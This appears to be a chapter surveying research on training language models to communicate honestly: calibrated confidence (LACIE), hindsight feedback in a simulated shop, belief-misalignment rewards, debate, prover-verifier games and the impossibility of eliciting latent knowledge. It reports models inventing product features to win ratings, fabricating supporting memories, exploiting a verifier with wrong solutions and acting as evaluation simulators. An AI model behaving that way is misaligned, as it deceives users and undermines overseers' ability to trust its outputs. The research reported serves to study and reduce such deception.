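Language models often sound as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to sound convincing when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong.

The researchers took 10,000 trivia questions with known answers and had Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer each one ten times. Another copy of Mistral played a listener who accepted or rejected each reply. Software blanked out the answer itself, so the listener had to judge each reply by its phrasing. Every reply fell into one of four groups, which the researchers ranked. The table shows the ranking and how many replies fell into each group in a later test with people.

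| Reply | Rank in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | Joint best | 31 | 30 |
| Wrong and rejected | Joint best | 10 | 24 |
| Right but rejected | Third | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong but accepted | Worst | 32 | 17 |

The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of replies to the same question and makes the higher-ranked one more likely relative to the other. DPO uses only the ranking, but example scores make the incentive easier to see. Suppose an accepted right answer and a rejected wrong answer each score 1 point, a rejected right answer scores 0.5 and an accepted wrong answer scores 0. Suppose also that the listener accepts replies that sound sure and rejects those that sound unsure, and that the speaker's answer is right with probability p. Sounding sure then scores p on average and sounding unsure scores 0.5p + (1 − p),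 so sounding sure is better only when p is above two thirds. If the reward were for acceptance alone, sounding sure would always be better.

In the test with people, five participants judged answers that supposedly came from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the participants already knew. Participants accepted 32 of 42 wrong replies from the model before training and 17 of 41 from the trained model, and they accepted right answers from both about equally often. Both versions gave 37 right answers, so the improvement came from how the model phrased its replies rather than from greater accuracy. Some of the additional rejected replies were probably statements such as "I don't know", since the trained model declined to answer about a quarter of the questions in the automatic tests.

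Five participants are very few, but the automatic tests found effects in the same direction for three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They also separate the effect of training with a listener from that of training on correctness alone. Given a random right reply and a random wrong reply from Mistral, the simulated listener had more confidence in the right one 54% of the time before training, 58% after training on correctness alone and 74% after LACIE. However, the model's added caution led this listener to accept fewer right answers, 55% after training compared with 76% before. On TruthfulQA, whose questions draw on popular misconceptions, Mistral's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

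The ranking covers the answer and the listener's verdict, but not what the speaker says in support. Before training, Mistral backed up its correct date for Pearl Harbor by "remembering" a lesson at school. A made-up memory attached to a right answer costs nothing under LACIE, just as an invented sighting of the real imposter cost the crewmates nothing. (The trained model's rationale for the same answer was "Pearl Harbor. Duh.")

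### Rating advice after the outcome

A trivia answer is already right or wrong when the speaker gives it, but the value of advice often becomes clear only later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in the simulated shop they later used to measure machine bullshit. This time the customer wants the cheapest product with the required feature.

The customer's actual benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. Television B costs $1,010, and the assistant has no information about its resolution. Buying C is worth 1, and buying A is worth 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. An assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended B, saying that it had 8K resolution, and the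 customer bought it.

Immediate feedback, given at that moment, depends on the customer's prediction, which the assistant has just influenced. A customer who believes the claim expects a benefit of 1, but if only one in five televisions with no listed resolution has 8K, the average benefit is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. Hindsight feedback is given after the customer learns the consequences, so it rewards the assistant for what the customer got.

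Collecting such feedback from real customers would be slow, and the bad advice would harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated both the customer and the outcome. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer. It consulted the assistant, chose a product, was told whether the product had the required feature, and then judged the service.

With immediate feedback, the assistant, a version of Llama 2, earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71. Customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the benefit 0.18. Even when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, the benefit was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by making a product sound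 better than it is. The outcomes were also easy to simulate because the shop's data already listed each product's features, and no such list exists for the effects of career advice.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people, who asked for product information and received replies the models had written in advance.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
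|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned products | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the better assistant. However, the study covered just ten shopping scenarios, and participants read about the outcome instead of experiencing it.

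There is less evidence about false claims. In several sample dialogues, the assistant trained on immediate feedback invents a feature, while the one trained with hindsight doesn't. Liang and colleagues' later figures for false claims in the shop compare the assistant before and after training on immediate satisfaction, so they don't show how much hindsight would have reduced such claims. On TrustLLM, a general set of tests, average accuracy on hallucination questions was 0.44 for the original Llama 3, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

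Hindsight can also leave a false claim undiscovered. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A and learned only about that product. It did have adjustable racks, so the customer had no reason to complain and could not tell that they had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues present this as a case of withheld information, but the assistant's statement was false too. They also tried revealing everything about all three products, which made ratings reflect how much customers benefited, but real buyers seldom learn that much about products they turned down.

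The outcome must also arrive soon enough to train on. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that remains if hindsight stops after N steps. As a share of the largest possible difference between two assistants, it is at most

γ^(N+1),

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If each day counts 0.9 times as much as the previous day, hindsight after 50 days leaves less than 1% of the possible difference unseen. If each day counts 0.99 times as much, it leaves up to 60%. Dependence on a chatbot, which may build up over months, is a problem of the second sort.

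Researchers are still looking for a substitute in such cases. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' wellbeing, says that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that people's own evaluations of a reply can change as its effects unfold. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several of the user's later behaviours, at different times, and letting developers decide which should count for or against a reply. These predictions give developers more information than a single heart emoji, but someone still has to decide whether a user who keeps coming back is satisfied or dependent.

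### Scoring the errors in the listener's beliefs

If the developer knows the facts that matter, the reward can depend on the listener's beliefs and needn't wait for an outcome. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained the seller in the house-viewing game on which Wei and colleagues later tested their prosecutors. They call their measure belief misalignment:

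(error in the buyer's beliefs at the end − error at the start) / number of messages from the seller.

The error is the sum, over the features of the house, of the distance between the truth (0 or 1) and the buyer's belief.

Suppose there are five features and the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each, for a total error of 2.5. The seller describes two features truthfully, lies about a third and doesn't mention the others. The buyer, who believes it all, now has an error of 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. The seller scores better than if it had said nothing, even if it lied about the one feature the buyer cared about. It would have scored better still by telling the truth about the third feature, which would have reduced the error to 1.0. But a developer who wants to know whether the seller lies should look at each feature separately.

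The measure agreed with people's judgements of deception better than the alternatives did. Across 60 dialogues, its correlation with human ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements and 0.74 for a measure of how much the buyer's beliefs moved in any direction. The belief-movement measure is similar to the influence reward of Jaques, who also worked on this paper. Taking the truth into account as well improved the correlation modestly.

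Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. The belief scores below run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Version of the seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| RL against belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline reduction of 77.6% is the fall from 0.49 to 0.11. The original measure is negative when the buyer ends up better informed, so the percentage depends on where the rescaling to 0–1 puts zero, and it isn't the share of lies that disappeared.

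The loss in task reward is about a quarter, though the paper calls it insignificant. Some of that loss may be harmless, since an honest seller ought to lose buyers whom the house doesn't suit. Imitating filtered dialogues halved the score with almost no loss in task reward, which makes it a serious alternative to RL here. Asking a model to be truthful was unreliable. In the house game, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score worsened from 0.67 without any special instruction to 0.75 with an instruction to be truthful.

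This reward covers more than the one in Among Us, which depended only on beliefs about who the imposter was. A false claim about any listed feature counts against the seller, but the reward wouldn't penalise a false claim about the neighbours if they aren't on the list. The buyer was a trusting language model, and another model estimated its beliefs. The researchers don't report testing the trained seller on people.

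### An opponent who can point out the error

The methods so far need an answer key or a known outcome. Debate replaces these with a second speaker, who gains by exposing flaws in the first one's case. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who couldn't see the story, picked an answer after three rounds. For comparison, a lone adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

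| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers made the speakers more persuasive mainly by having them draft up to 16 arguments and using the one that a separate model predicted would appeal most to the judge. This selection didn't use the answer key, so it favoured persuading the judge whether or not the answer was correct. Greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate when there was a lone adviser, but more accurate when there were two debaters.

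The contrast is partly arithmetic. If a lone adviser always persuades the judge, the judge is right only half the time, because half the assigned answers are wrong. In a debate, one side has to lose, so persuasive skill can help the judge if it helps the side with the right answer more. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of d points gives a winning chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). If having the right answer gives a debater a 100-point lead, the judge is right 64% of the time, and with a 200-point lead, 76%. In their tournament, the advantage of having the right answer grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

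Selecting among drafts is milder than training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, mention a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan in which training made debaters more convincing and judges more accurate. But Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions under time limits. According to Khan and colleagues, a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues on the same kind of story also found no benefit when language models did the debating.

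Khan and colleagues' debaters also had a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word. Without it, the researchers say, a debater could make up a different story, and a judge who couldn't see the text would have no way to find out. The simulated prosecutor made up its handwritten confession in the same way. Verification alone doesn't prevent misleading quotation, which fooled one of Wen and colleagues' raters, but an opponent can quote the lines that point the other way. When human judges in debates got an answer wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations.

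### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI also used an adversary, but trained the listener against it. A large model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. In its helpful role, the prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions, and in its sneaky role, it should do so with wrong ones. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the provers so far, so that it learns to catch tricks that worked on earlier verifiers.

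Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. In the helpful role, the prover earns

- V if V is above zero and the solution is correct,
- −V if V is above zero and the solution is wrong,
- −1 if V is zero or below.

The sneaky role reverses the first two signs. A helpful prover loses more for a very convincing wrong solution than for a slightly convincing one, but it can lose even more for a correct solution that fails to convince. It loses 0.1 for a wrong solution with a score of 0.1, and 1 for a correct solution with a score of −0.1. LACIE instead penalises a convincing wrong answer more than an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let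 the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

Training on correctness alone produced the most accurate prover, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes and took longer. (Wen and colleagues' control run likewise gained accuracy without becoming more convincing.) The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained on correctness alone but more accurate than the original model, and people could check its solutions as well as the original model's. The researchers call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a developer might avoid it by using one model to find the answer, with no requirement that its work be readable, and a second to explain it.

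They also rewarded a prover for the verifier's score alone. In the early rounds, the prover learned to exploit the verifier, and fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions ended up correct. Because the prover had started out fairly good at maths, this is a very clear case of a speaker shifting from informing to steering. After the verifier was retrained on the failures, later attacks took longer, and verifiers of a suitable size eventually withstood a whole training run. But in a pilot study, which the researchers warn had flaws, people didn't become noticeably better at judging the prover's solutions.

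The size of the verifier mattered in the main experiment too. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover failed to become more robust. The researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. The method also produces a model trained, in its sneaky role, to write wrong solutions with subtle flaws. Such a model is useful for training critics but unsuitable for release.

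Every round of training the prover and the verifier relied on known answers to determine which solutions were right. Kirchner and colleagues hoped the prover would also write checkable solutions in subjects without an answer key, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this.

### When nobody can check the answer

An AI system may know things that nobody can check, and this is where its knowledge is most valuable. The problem of training a system to report what it believes in such cases is called eliciting latent knowledge. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this problem. They contrast an honest speaker, which reports what it thinks most probable, with an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the evaluator would conclude.

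Suppose the water-filter company rewards its model when its description of a filter matches laboratory test results. The test can't detect a chemical that a few filters release into the water, but the model can recognise these filters from their materials.

If the training data includes some of these filters, the laboratory passes them as clean, and the model earns its reward by calling them clean. An honest model would lose reward on each one. The first theorem covers this case. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the speaker can learn to predict, every speaker that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest.

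If the training data includes none of the leaking filters, the laboratory is always right, so the honest model and the simulator give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when the company starts selling a filter that leaks. According to the second theorem, if training does not favour any of the speakers that do equally well on the training data, it may produce the simulator, even though all the feedback was correct.

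The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is, and real training methods favour some outcomes over others. The KL penalty discourages large changes, so a model that starts out fairly honest may well stay so. LACIE's gains on TruthfulQA are a hopeful sign that truthfulness can spread to new questions. But TruthfulQA has an answer key, so a speaker that had learned to predict the key would score just as well as an honest one.

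The theorems also apply to the other rewards. A customer who never hears about dishwasher B is an evaluator with a predictable blind spot, and so is a verifier that always misses the same kind of algebra mistake. Debate can give the judge better information, because the opponent has a reason to mention the leak. But if judges predictably fall for some kind of argument even after hearing the reply, debaters trained to win will learn to use it.

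Better instruments can make a hidden fact checkable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle then saw it through a telescope in 1846. Developers could also look inside the model, since the impossibility result concerns feedback that depends only on behaviour. Probes try to do this, with mixed results so far.

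*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another approach to the problem. During training, the model is told how good the current evaluator is, and it learns to answer under evaluators of varying quality. In use, it is asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, in the hope that it will extrapolate from the imperfect ones it was trained with. The filter company could test part of this by keeping its best instrument out of training and checking whether the model's answers agree with that instrument on leaking filters. It could not use this test for a chemical that none of the company's instruments can detect.
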